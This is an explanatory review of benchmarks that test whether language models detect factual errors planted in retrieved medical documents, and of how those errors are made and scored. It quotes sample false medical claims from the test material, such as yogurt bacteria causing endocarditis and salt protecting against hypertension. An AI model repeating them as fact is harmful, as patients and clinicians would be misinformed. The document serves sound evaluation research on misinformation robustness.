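# Testing Whether Language Models Detect Factual Errors in Retrieved Medical Documents, and the Limits of GPT-Based Grading

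## Medical question answering from retrieved documents, and what it means to detect a false one

Medical question answering means giving correct answers, in ordinary language, to medical questions from clinicians, patients or exams. Large language models now answer many of these questions. Many systems first search for documents and put them into the model's prompt, so that the model doesn't answer from memory alone. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It ties the answer to sources, but a document with factual errors can end up in the prompt. Since 2023, researchers have been building tests of whether models detect such errors.

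Clinicians already ask AI questions on a large scale. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a JAMA study, reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked one platform 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. The platform's answers include references. Of the questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a bad source led to a bad answer.

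### From question to answer

A basic RAG system works in four steps.

1. A user asks a question.
2. A search program compares the question with a large collection of texts and picks out the closest ones. Usually it turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers (a vector) and takes the passages whose vectors lie nearest to the question's.
3. The system pastes those passages into the model's prompt, along with the question and some instructions.
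4. The model writes an answer.

*Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a retrieval system that searches 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and Wikipedia. Before searching, a model breaks the question into several narrower topics, because a single search tends to return near-duplicates.

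In step 4, the model also draws on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training (the "parameters" are the numbers that training adjusts). Documents help most where this knowledge is limited. Ngo and colleagues found that 20 retrieved documents raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.7% to 87.2% on BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams, the stronger GPT-4o did slightly worse with 20 documents than with none (86.9% against 89.5%), even though nobody had tampered with the documents.

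A retrieved document can be a poor source because it is irrelevant or because it is false. An irrelevant document has no bearing on the question, though everything in it may be true, such as a passage on atmospheric gases retrieved for a question about diabetes. A false document is on topic but states something factually wrong. A model can spot an irrelevant document just by comparing it with the question, since both are in the prompt, but to spot a false one it needs information from outside that document, either parametric knowledge or another document that disagrees. The search step does little to exclude false documents because it ranks texts by how close they are to the question, and a text about Parkinson's drugs stays close to a question about Parkinson's drugs even if one drug's name is swapped for another.

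False medical documents turn up outside the laboratory. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes how researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented the disease to users as real. The papers were preprints, which anyone can post without review. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one of the researchers, Osmanovic Thunström, called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" in an interview. A document can also be wrong without being fabricated, because medical knowledge changes and an honest abstract can go out of date. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models medical abstracts that closely resembled one another but disagreed, and the models' answers became less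 consistent and less accurate.

A model can respond reasonably to a false document in at least four ways, which people tend to lump together under the word "detect". It can flag the document as containing an error, supply the right fact in place of the wrong one, answer the user's question correctly despite the document, or decline to answer.

### The first test with planted errors: RGB

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGB, the benchmark whose pattern later tests followed. Its questions, in English and Chinese, are not medical and come mostly from recent news. One of its four parts tests counterfactual robustness, the paper's term for how a model copes with factual errors in its documents.

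This test required questions that the model could already answer, since otherwise it could not detect that a document was wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT generate questions and answers from its own knowledge, then checked the answers by hand. They fetched real documents from the web and manually changed the answers in them. This gave 200 questions, half in each language, and the model received five documents with each question.

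The prompt warned the model that documents "may contain noisy or factually incorrect information". If the model found factual errors, it was to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and then give the correct answer. A program could count the responses containing that sentence. Models don't always follow instructions exactly, so Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge whether the responses pointed out an error in other words.

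They tested six models, but reported results only where a model got more than 70% of the questions right with no documents at all. Two models passed, one of them in both languages. (ChatGPT had written the questions from its own knowledge, which may be part of why most of the others did not.)

| Model and language | Right without documents | Right with false documents | Errors detected, by the fixed sentence | Errors detected, as judged by ChatGPT |
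| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 5% | 4% |

ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 89% to 9%. It followed the false documents almost every time, even though the prompt included a warning and the model could answer nearly all of these questions correctly without them.

Chen and colleagues fairly caution that RAG is not designed to correct its own documents. It assumes that the model lacks the knowledge and needs the documents to provide it, so a model that overrules them is, in a sense, not using the system as intended. Some of the drop from 89% to 9% therefore reflects how RAG normally works. But the prompt in this test gave different instructions, and Chen and colleagues argue that the problem matters in practice anyway, because the web is full of false information and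 the models had no safeguard against it.

ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, but the effect persists at least in part in newer ones. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), a model that answered 92.8% of the questions in a test called CounterFact correctly from memory answered 36.0% correctly when given misleading context. Instructions to put truth first and treat the context with suspicion were not enough to fix this. In *IRB* (2026), by contrast, models that had the right information mostly kept to it when the search returned wrong results. However, those results came from failed searches, which may be easier to disregard than a document altered to mislead.

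### MedRGB

In November 2024, Ngo and colleagues adapted RGB's design to medicine as MedRGB. The benchmark has 3,480 multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,089 from the medical parts of the general exam collection MMLU, 618 from BioASQ and 500 from PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. It tests models in four scenarios. The standard test supplies ordinary retrieved documents. The sufficiency test mixes in irrelevant documents and lets the model reply "insufficient information". In the integration test, the model answers a sub-question about each relevant document as well as the main question. The robustness test keeps the sub-questions but replaces some of the documents with false versions that GPT-4o wrote from the originals. The share of correct documents (p) varies from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. The group ran seven models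 on the standard test and three of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b) on the other scenarios. They presented the work again in January 2026, at a workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, as *MedRGB* (2026).

The main questions have lettered options, so a program can mark them. Sub-answers are harder to mark automatically because each is a few words of free text, and the same medical fact can be worded differently. With ten documents per question and six values of p, a single model produces over 200,000 sub-answers in the robustness test, far more than clinicians could mark by hand. Ngo and colleagues therefore had a GPT model compare each sub-answer with the reference answer and score it 1, 0.5 or 0.

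### A Parkinson's question with five false documents

Ngo and colleagues give one robustness case in full. A 65-year-old man has growing stiffness in his arms and legs, slow movements, a tremor at rest and a shuffling walk. A doctor prescribes him an antiviral drug, and his symptoms improve. Was the drug amantadine, ribavirin, levodopa or zidovudine?

The symptoms are those of Parkinson's disease, and the word "antiviral" in the question determines the answer. Levodopa is the main drug for Parkinson's, but it is not an antiviral. Amantadine is an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's. *Moving to a non-dopaminergic approach for the treatment of OFF fluctuations*, a review of Parkinson's drugs, reports that amantadine came on the market in 1966 as an influenza drug, and that its effect on Parkinson's was discovered by chance when a patient took it to prevent flu and her stiffness and tremors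 eased.

The model received five documents, all false. One reported that vitamin C infusions had improved movement in 21 patients with late-stage Parkinson's. Another credited homeopathy with revolutionising treatment of the disease. A third described excessive hair growth as a major challenge in caring for these patients. A fourth recommended the common painkillers ibuprofen and acetaminophen for freezing of gait, in which patients suddenly cannot step forward. The last reported that vitamin C had caused Parkinson-like symptoms in two people being treated for hepatitis C.

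Ngo and colleagues identify the documents only by index numbers, but the wording can be traced to real papers. The vitamin C abstract follows *Amantadine infusion in treatment of motor fluctuations and dyskinesias in Parkinson's disease* (Růžička, Streitová, Jech and colleagues, 2000) nearly word for word, with the same 21 patients, seven days of infusions and improvement in motor scores. The real drug was amantadine, so the original document contained the right answer to the main question, and the alteration removed it. In the review *Freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the drugs for freezing of gait were istradefylline and rasagiline. The hepatitis patients match a case report, *Parkinsonism in patients with chronic hepatitis C treated with interferon-α2b* (Kajihara, Montagnese and colleagues, 2010), and vitamin C replaced interferon-α2b in the altered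 version.

The model marked all five documents as factually correct, and its sub-answers repeated their false claims: homeopathic therapies, excessive hair growth, vitamin C infusions, vitamin C again, and ibuprofen and acetaminophen. On the main question, it noted that vitamin C is "not a standard treatment for PD". This is true and should have cast some doubt on the document it had just marked correct. It also cited vitamin C as a treatment for Parkinson's in one step and as a cause of Parkinson-like symptoms in the next, without addressing the conflict. It then called ribavirin the only antiviral mentioned, rejected it as an unlikely Parkinson's drug, and chose levodopa.

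The false documents may have caused the wrong answer, but we can't tell from this case. None of the five recommends levodopa, and Ngo and colleagues do not show what the model answers to this question with no documents, or with the five originals. It might have missed the word "antiviral" anyway. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) addresses this problem by first asking every question without documents and keeping only the ones the model gets right, so that any later mistake points to the documents. If the false documents did do harm in the Parkinson's case, they most likely did so by omission, since the true abstract would have given the model the word "amantadine".

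### Four behaviours that come apart

In the Parkinson's case, the model flagged nothing, corrected nothing and got the final answer wrong. MedRGB's full results show fairly clearly that these three failures often don't all occur together.

When all five documents were false, GPT-4o-mini flagged 14.4% of them on MedQA but still answered 71.4% of the main questions correctly, the same score as with five correct documents. It cannot have flagged all five documents on more than 14.4% of the questions, so on at least 57% of them it answered correctly while missing at least one false document. Parametric knowledge must account for a lot of this. Luck accounts for some, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Many false documents also concern a side issue, such as hair growth, and an error there need not stop the model from picking the right drug.

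In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to judging RAG by its final answers alone, because a right answer doesn't show whether the model followed the documents or its own knowledge. Their method asks for one answer based on the documents and a separate one based on the model's own knowledge.

A model that flags more false documents also doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly. On BioASQ, again with five false documents, GPT-3.5 flagged 28.8% of them, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but it answered fewer of the main questions correctly (63.3% compared with 70.6%).

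Flagging an error and knowing the right fact are also separate skills. In RGB, ChatGPT gave the correct English answer in only 57% of the cases where it had noticed an error. The gap is wider in MedRGB. With ten false documents per question on BioASQ, GPT-3.5 flagged 28.2% of the documents, but its sub-answers earned only 8.3% of the available marks, so at least seven in ten of its flags came without a fully correct replacement. Llama-3-70b flagged only 7.8% but earned 11.6%, so some of its marks must have come from sub-answers about documents it had called correct, unless the GPT grader gave credit by mistake, which is possible. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts and found that they could often tell that a text contained an error but had trouble locating it.

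Declining to answer is different again, because a model can decline a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old woman with hives that come and go. Without documents, the model correctly chose to treat the symptoms. With five irrelevant documents, it identified all five as irrelevant but replied "insufficient information", although the prompt allowed it to answer from its own knowledge if it was certain. GPT-4o-mini answered 82.9% of the BioASQ questions correctly with no documents, but declined 90.0% of the time when given five irrelevant ones.

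The robustness test uses false documents instead of irrelevant ones, and its instructions ask for a definite answer without offering "insufficient information" as a choice. The model in the Parkinson's case therefore had no permitted way to say that its sources looked unreliable and decline to answer. By contrast, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which tests small models on general questions, counts only declining as correct when the context is misleading. A model that recognized the vitamin C paper as false and answered "amantadine" from memory would get full marks on MedRGB's main question but fail under those rules.

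## How false medical documents are made for a test

GPT-4o produced most of the material in MedRGB's robustness test. It chose the search topics, wrote the sub-questions and their reference answers, and turned true documents into false ones. What the test measures therefore depends heavily on the instructions Ngo and colleagues gave GPT-4o.

### MedRGB's pipeline

Ngo and colleagues built the test in five steps.

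1. GPT-4o writes a ranked list of search topics for the main question. In the prompt's sample case, a question about the most common cause of acute pancreatitis leads to three searches: one on the most common cause, one on gallstones and alcohol, and one on high blood fats and medications.
2. A search program fetches documents for each topic. Offline, a retriever called MedCPT, built for biomedical text, takes the three closest passages per topic from MedCorp, the collection of medical texts and Wikipedia articles. Online, Google returns web pages, and GPT-4o ranks them and summarises the useful parts. On the online route, even the "original" document is GPT-4o's own prose.
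3. GPT-4o writes one sub-question per document, with a reference answer of at most four to five words taken directly from the text. For a passage on diabetes drugs, the sample sub-question asks for the primary medication, and the reference answer is "Metformin".
4. GPT-4o gets the sub-question, the reference answer and the document. It returns a contrary answer and a new version of the document that supports it, up to 400 words long.
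5. Ngo and colleagues mix original and false documents to reach each value of p, the share of correct ones. With five documents, p = 20 means one correct document and four false ones.

The tested model gets the mixed documents, the main question and the sub-questions. Its prompt includes a warning that some documents may contain factual errors. For each document, the model has to give an error flag and a sub-answer of four to five words. If it judges the document correct, it copies the sub-answer from the text. If not, it should supply the right fact without mentioning the wrong one. The prompt also contains a worked example with three documents on type 2 diabetes, two of them false. One of the false ones describes the disease as "characterized by excessive insulin production". This example is debatable, since many patients do overproduce insulin in the early years of the disease.

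Step 3 requires each sub-question to concern information that appears in only one of the documents, which makes the errors harder to detect. Once GPT-4o has falsified that document, the others will usually contain nothing that contradicts it. The model being tested then has to rely on its parametric knowledge or on something odd in the text.

Some of these facts are too obscure for anyone to know from memory. Ngo and colleagues print an example about a young gymnast whose periods have stopped. It comes from the integration test, but the robustness test reuses that test's sub-questions. One sub-question asks what caused missed periods among teenage girls after a flood. Another asks what condition "the 17-year-old girl with anorexia nervosa" experienced. The answer is a fault in the heart's natural pacemaker that showed up during exercise, and it seems to come from a report on a single patient.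 If GPT-4o replaced that fault with a different heart problem, even a cardiologist couldn't tell.

### Minimal edits and made-up documents

Ngo and colleagues state that the false answer should contradict the original, and that the document should be changed convincingly but as little as possible. The shortened prompt in the main part of their paper likewise includes the instruction to "minimally edit the original document".

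The full prompt in the appendix doesn't tell GPT-4o to keep the edit small. GPT-4o must produce an answer that is "completely made up and factually incorrect" and back it with "completely made-up, factually incorrect information". The prompt does call the new document a modified version of the old one, and says it should be "coherent and persuasive despite being entirely false". But it's hard to be persuasive while making everything up, and the prompt's two examples put invention ahead of persuasiveness.

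The first example starts from a true passage about infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves. *Staphylococcus aureus* is its leading cause in people who inject drugs. In the false version, the leading cause is *Lactobacillus acidophilus*, a "beneficial bacterium, commonly found in yogurt". It supposedly enters the blood through probiotic supplements that drug users take to boost their immune systems, then forms "protective biofilms" and regenerates the heart valves. Patients in this version often have no symptoms, though some report more energy and better digestion.

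The second example is about high blood pressure. The true passage cites a World Health Organization estimate that 31.1% of adults have it, which the false passage replaces with an estimate of 3.7% from the "World Relaxation Organization". The false passage also raises the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 200/150, and lists large quantities of salt, a sedentary lifestyle and a high body mass index as protective.

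Language models tend to imitate the examples in their prompts, so these two examples probably shaped the benchmark at least as much as the stated aim did. The five false documents in the Parkinson's case vary in how much of their content is false. The vitamin C infusion abstract is close to a minimal edit. The abstract on freezing of gait is subtler still. It is a long summary of mechanisms, risk factors and brain stimulation, and the planted error is a pair of painkillers in one sentence. The homeopathy document is false almost from start to finish, and the hair-growth document invents a major symptom and then discusses grooming and hair removal at length.

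### What it takes to notice the error

A reader would need some medical knowledge to reject the 3.7% figure in the hypertension document, but little more than common sense to reject its claim that salt and inactivity protect against high blood pressure. Anyone who knows that there is no World Relaxation Organization could also spot a problem without medical knowledge. The endocarditis document also contradicts itself, because it describes a heart infection that repairs the heart. If a model flagged an error in either document, the flag wouldn't show which of these clues the model had used.

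Writing style may also reveal which documents are false. When the originals come from MedCorp, people wrote the true documents and GPT-4o wrote the false ones. A model might flag a document because it reads like machine-written text, or because its tone is wrong for a medical abstract ("revolutionized the treatment of this disorder", in the homeopathy case). A simple control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the true documents too, without changing any facts, but Ngo and colleagues don't describe one.

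These clues should all make detection easier, so a low detection rate on documents like these is stronger evidence of a weakness in the model than the same rate on subtle errors. But a model can't be faulted for missing errors in obscure facts about single patients. MedRGB's figures average over both kinds of error, and Ngo and colleagues don't sort the false documents by how hard they are to spot.

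### Planting errors under tighter control

In RGB, Chen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by hand-editing facts that ChatGPT could already state correctly, such as that Abdulrazak Gurnah won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. Hand-edited documents contain little odd prose that would reveal the error, and a model that can already state the correct fact has the information needed to identify the error. But the method is slow and produced only 200 questions, and other models may not be able to state the same facts as ChatGPT.

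*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar edit because its method, which trains models to resist bad documents, needs many of them. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generates a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as a person for a person or a place for a place, then rewrites the passage around it in a similar style. If the question is which album contains Pink Floyd's song "Time", the false document names *Wish You Were Here*, another Pink Floyd album, instead of *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

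Tu and colleagues used general questions, but the same-type rule would suit medicine well. For the endocarditis question, the false answer might have been a streptococcus, which also infects heart valves. To catch the error, a model would have had to know which bacterium more often causes endocarditis in people who inject drugs. Unlike yogurt bacteria, a plausible wrong answer may turn out to be partly right, so somebody with medical training would have to check it.

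A test can also vary the size of the error. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took drug pages from UpToDate, a reference website that many clinicians use, and had GPT-4o write questions whose answers were doses in milligrams. GPT-4o then filtered out ambiguous questions and those with wrong units, leaving 249. For each question, the researchers multiplied the true dose by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10, and had GPT-4o rewrite the excerpt to match each altered dose. For example, the page on olanzapine gives a maximum of 30 mg a day for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders, and altered versions gave 3, 12, 45 or 300 mg.

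For names, which can't be multiplied as numbers can, they used three grades of change: slight, significant and comical. "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth, so test designers can raise or lower scores by choosing bigger or smaller errors. MedRGB doesn't grade its errors this way, and its examples are close to the comical grade.

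Wu and colleagues point out that if every document in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. They therefore included cases where the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong. MedRGB's mixtures of true and false documents serve a similar purpose, provided that the results count both true documents that the model flags as false and false documents that it misses.

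### Four substitutes for a treatment

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating medical knowledge from common sense. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from questions about whether one treatment's results are better than, worse than or similar to another's. The questions come from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of the trials on a medical topic. Each question comes with reports of the trials that answer it, about two on average. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, using four kinds of substitute, and left everything else alone.

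| Substitute | Examples | What a model would need in order to object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsense word | blirbex, blazik | It has no prior knowledge of the word to draw on |
| Another medical treatment | penicillin, insulin | Medical knowledge |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | Common sense |
| Poison or illicit drug | mustard gas, heroin | Basic medical knowledge and safety training |

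The nonsense words are the baseline. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, so a model that accepts a trial of it hasn't clearly made a mistake. If the model treats a bowling ball the same way, it isn't using common sense. The nine tested models' final answers differed little between the four kinds of word. The trial report around the word stays the same, so differences in style, length or statistics don't affect the comparison.

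Mo and colleagues checked the nonsense words against the Merriam-Webster dictionary and Wikipedia. A clinician on the team judged whether each substitute treatment overlapped in use with the original. Where a substance is dangerous mainly in overdose, they added a label, as in "cocaine (toxic dose)", so that no reader could take it for a medical use. They also inspected 50 altered records of each kind and every record in the poison group. That group had 809 records from 203 questions, because GPT-5-mini refused to write three.

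Substituting real drugs remains tricky even with a clinician's help, because old drugs sometimes turn out to have new uses. The first report that amantadine eased Parkinson's disease would have looked like a planted error. MedCounterFact also can't measure correction as MedRGB does. Since the question is now about bowling balls too, there is no right fact to restore, and a model can at best express doubt or reject the premise.

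### Errors from people with medical training

For *MEDEC* (2024), Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues had people with medical training insert errors into clinical texts. The dataset contains 3,848 texts, each either correct or containing one error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug or causal organism. The texts are notes about patients, but the same methods would work on retrieved literature.

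Most of the texts come from MedQA, one of the exam sets that MedRGB uses. Four annotators first removed exam questions that were wrong or ambiguous, then inserted one of the wrong options into each patient's story. In one case, a newborn has signs of a broken collarbone, and the right step is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt. The wrong options include surgery, a splint and an MRI scan. Exam writers choose such options to tempt people who half know the subject, so they make plausible errors. The annotators also made a correct version of each story by inserting the right option in the same way. Because both versions were rewritten, a model gains little by noticing odd prose.

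The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Four medical students altered half of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but distinct one. They had to justify each error in writing. Each error also had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader can find it from the note alone. This requirement is the reverse of MedRGB's rule that each fact should appear in only one document.

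Ben Abacha and colleagues then gave 569 of the texts to two doctors, who correctly judged whether a text contained an error 80% and 72% of the time. So doctors fairly often missed single errors that medically trained people had planted with some care. MedRGB has no comparable human score, so it is not known what share of its false documents a clinician would flag.

*MEDIC* (2024) uses MEDEC to evaluate medical models but lists its limit of one error per note as a weakness, since real notes can have several. *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises MEDEC for covering only one language and too few types of error, and offers an alternative benchmark annotated by clinical experts. According to *MedGuards* (2026), the MedErrBench benchmark has 2,506 texts: 1,024 in English, 1,000 in Chinese and 482 in Arabic.

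It takes much less work to falsify only the labels and leave the text unchanged. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2024) did this for a benchmark called BioRAB, where the search step fetched worked examples, each a text with its label. They made 20, 80 or 100% of the labels wrong, for instance by changing "True" to "False". With this method, researchers know exactly what is wrong, and the writing style can't reveal the error. But a mislabelled example is quite different from what a clinician would call a false document.

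### False documents that already exist

There is enough medical misinformation online that testers don't have to write their own. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues used web pages from the 2020 and 2021 Health Misinformation Tracks of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. The 2020 track covers COVID-19 treatments, and the 2021 track covers treatments in general, with questions such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had rated the pages for correctness, credibility and usefulness. Amirshahi and colleagues kept the 49 questions that had at least one clearly helpful and one clearly harmful page, and used up to ten of each per question, for a total of 422 helpful and 296 harmful pages.

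Real pages contain the persuasion, half-truths and bad sourcing that a deployed system would meet, but they give the tester less control. A harmful page and a helpful page on zinc differ in author, length and tone as well as in their main claim, so any of these could cause a difference in the model's answers. The assessors also rated whole pages, and a harmful page can contain many true statements.

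Amirshahi and colleagues compared these pages with six sets of model-written ones from earlier work by Bigdeli and others. Some of the six sets reword existing harmful pages. One, "fact-inversion", flips the claims in helpful pages, much as MedRGB does. Another, "Liar", uses only the question and the wrong conclusion to generate pages. GPT-4.1 answered least accurately when given the Liar pages, which suggests that fully invented documents can mislead a model more than real misinformation does. MedRGB's examples may therefore be unconvincing more because they are comical than because they are invented.

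Retracted papers are another natural source because they have the style and detail of real research. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 high-profile retracted articles and compared the results with those for 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. The models were given titles and abstracts, and in over 80% of cases they wrongly answered that a retracted article had not been retracted. But journals also retract papers for plagiarism and ethical breaches, so the findings in a retracted paper may be true. To use retracted papers as false documents, researchers would have to select those whose central claim turned out to be false.

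### Whether the planted errors are valid

A planted error is a fair test only if the original text is true and the altered text is false. The tests differ a lot in how thoroughly anyone checked this, and in whether a model that helped make the test was also evaluated on it.

| Test | Who wrote the false text | What checks the researchers describe | Did a model that helped to make the test also take it? |
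| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedRGB | GPT-4o | None on the altered texts | GPT-4o didn't take the robustness test, but two other GPT models did |
| RGB | Researchers | Researchers verified the true answers | Yes, ChatGPT, which wrote the questions |
| ClashEval, drug doses | GPT-4o | GPT-4o checked the questions | Yes |
| MedCounterFact | GPT-5-mini | Researchers inspected samples and all poison cases | Yes |
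| MEDEC | Annotators with medical training | Annotators checked the source questions, and two doctors took the test | No model wrote the errors, though a program suggested some terms |
| TREC web pages | Authors on the web | Human assessors rated the pages | No |

Without this check, MedRGB can mislabel documents in both directions. GPT-4o had to write an answer that strongly contrasts with the original, but medical studies sometimes reach opposite findings, so some "false" documents may be defensible. Any unaltered document counts as correct, so a model loses credit if it correctly flags a retrieved abstract as out of date. A clinician could estimate how common both problems are by reviewing a random sample of a few hundred documents.

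The effect of using one model family throughout is harder to predict. GPT-4o wrote the false documents, and two of the three models in the robustness test are related to it. Related models may have learned the same facts, which might help GPT-4o-mini, for example, detect GPT-4o's false statements. They may also share a writing style, which could make the false documents harder for them to detect. Llama-3-70b, the only unrelated model, flagged the smallest share of documents on all four question sets when all five documents were false. That is consistent with shared knowledge among the GPT models, but Llama may flag fewer documents of any kind, and one unrelated model isn't enough to tell. Repeating the test with false documents written by two or three unrelated models would settle the question.

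Tests also differ in whether the false fact bears on the main question. In RGB, RbFT and ClashEval, the altered fact is the answer itself, and a harmful TREC page argues for the wrong answer to the user's question. A model that accepts such a document's claim will get the question wrong. In MedRGB, GPT-4o falsifies the answer to a sub-question, and each sub-question is supposed to explore a "different but related aspect" of the main one. The prompt for writing false documents doesn't include the main question or its options, so GPT-4o couldn't tailor the false fact to them.

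That probably explains much of why GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA didn't fall when all its documents were false. MedRGB's main-question accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model resists false information unless the false documents that are relevant to the answer are separated from those that aren't. Ngo and colleagues don't report this split, but researchers could make it from the benchmark's files by marking whether each false document supports a wrong option, removes the evidence for the right one, or does neither.

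## How a factual error detection rate is calculated and read

Error flags measure detection more directly than final answers do, because the model has to give a verdict on every document. Ngo and colleagues report these verdicts as a "factual error detection rate". Their numbers don't fit the obvious reading of that rate, which is the share of false documents that a model caught. Under the reading that does fit, a different model looks best.

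### The task and its four outcomes

For each sub-question, MedRGB's form has fields for an error flag, a sub-answer and the ID of the document it concerns. The model completes the form for all five or ten documents before it reasons step by step, and it then reasons only about the main question. It therefore writes each flag before it has written any reasoning about the document. Asking for that reasoning first might well raise the detection rate, but MedRGB doesn't test this.

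A document is either false or correct, and the model either flags it as false or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The percentages below are for GPT-3.5 on BioASQ with five documents. The top row comes from the run where every document was false, and the bottom row from the run where every document was correct.

| | Model flags the document | Model doesn't flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
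| False document | Hit: 28.8% | Miss: 71.2% |
| Correct document | False alarm: 11.9% | Correct acceptance: 88.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of false documents that the model flags, here 28.8%. Specificity is the share of correct documents that it leaves unflagged, here 88.1%.

Ngo and colleagues write that the models have a high "false positive rate" and describe them as "mostly accepting the misinformation as truth". They are treating the label "true" as the positive result, so their false positives are the misses in the table. The phrase is easy to misread because a positive result in medical testing means that the test found what it was looking for. Here that would be a factual error, so a false positive would be a correct document that the model wrongly flagged.

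### What MedRGB's rate counts

Ngo and colleagues print no formula for their detection rate, so its definition can only be inferred from their results. The best evidence is the run with p = 100, where Llama-3-70b scores 99.5% on BioASQ even though every document is correct. The rate is therefore probably not the share of errors caught, since calculating that share with no errors would mean dividing by zero.

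The simplest explanation is that the rate is the share of all documents that the model labelled correctly, whether the right label was "true" or "false". The score at p = 0 is then the sensitivity, the score at p = 100 is the specificity, and a mixture should score roughly the weighted average of the two:

detection rate ≈ p × specificity + (1 − p) × sensitivity

For Llama-3-70b on BioASQ with five documents, sensitivity is 8.3% and specificity is 99.5%. If one of the five documents is correct, weighting specificity by the share of correct documents and sensitivity by the share of incorrect ones gives 0.2 × 99.5 + 0.8 × 8.3 = 26.5.

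| Share of correct documents (p) | Formula | Reported | A model that never flags anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | (sensitivity) | 8.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 26.5 | 27.4 | 20 |
| 40% | 44.8 | 44.6 | 40 |
| 60% | 63.0 | 63.5 | 60 |
| 80% | 81.3 | 80.1 | 80 |
| 100% | (specificity) | 99.5 | 100 |

The formula also fits MedRGB's 48 five-document results for mixtures (three models, four question sets, four values of p), with an average error of 1.9 percentage points and a maximum of 4.7. The reported figure is higher than the formula's in 42 of the 48 cases, so the models seem to do slightly better when true and false documents appear together. Reading the rate as the share of documents labelled "true" fails, because it would mean that Llama rejected nearly 92% of the false documents and almost none of the correct ones.

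In the last column of the table, a model that never flags anything scores exactly p. Most of Llama's climb from 8.3 to 99.5 comes from the tester replacing false documents with correct ones, not from the model getting better at detecting errors. Ngo and colleagues observe that models struggle to identify misinformation when p is low. The rate is low there, but it would rise with p even if the model caught the same fraction of false documents in every run.

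A model can also score lower than one that never flags an error. At p = 80 with five documents, GPT-3.5 scores between 76.0 and 79.0 on the four question sets, where such a model would score 80 on each.

### Where the formula fits less well

The fit is poorer for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. On BioASQ, the formula gives 30.4 at p = 20 and 78.5 at p = 80, while Ngo and colleagues report 35.3 and 73.9. On the other three question sets, the reported figure is also above the formula's value at p = 20 and below it at p = 80.

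The formula assumes that a model's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every mixture, but GPT-4o-mini's must have changed. At p = 20, labelling every correct document correctly would have given it only 20 of its 35.3 points. At least 15.3 points must therefore have come from the false documents, which make up 80% of the total, so it caught at least 19.1% of them, compared with 14.3% when all ten documents were false. At p = 80, a similar calculation shows that it labelled at most 92.4% of the correct documents correctly, compared with 94.6% when all ten were correct.

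One possible cause of the surplus at p = 20 and the shortfall at p = 80 is that a mixture makes the model more likely to flag documents of both kinds. Ngo and colleagues suggest a similar effect for irrelevant documents, in which a model given good and bad documents together can identify what distinguishes them, and its criteria change.

Mistakes in filling in the form may also contribute. Ngo and colleagues mention that models given many sub-questions sometimes skip some, and a missing flag presumably counts as wrong. With ten documents, a model might also attach a flag to the wrong one, which lowers the score when the documents are a mixture but has no effect when all are false or all are correct. But neither mistake can explain why the score at p = 20 is too high. The models' raw outputs would show how often each happened.

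### Comparing models without the mixture

Ngo and colleagues single out GPT-3.5 as having the highest detection rate. On BioASQ with five documents, it has the highest rate when every document is false but the lowest by p = 80. According to the formula, Llama overtakes GPT-3.5 when about 64% of the documents are correct. The ranking therefore depends on how many false documents the tester chose to include.

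A standard way to address this is Youden's J statistic, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect detector scores 1. A model scores 0 if its flags are unrelated to whether there is an error, or if it flags everything or nothing.

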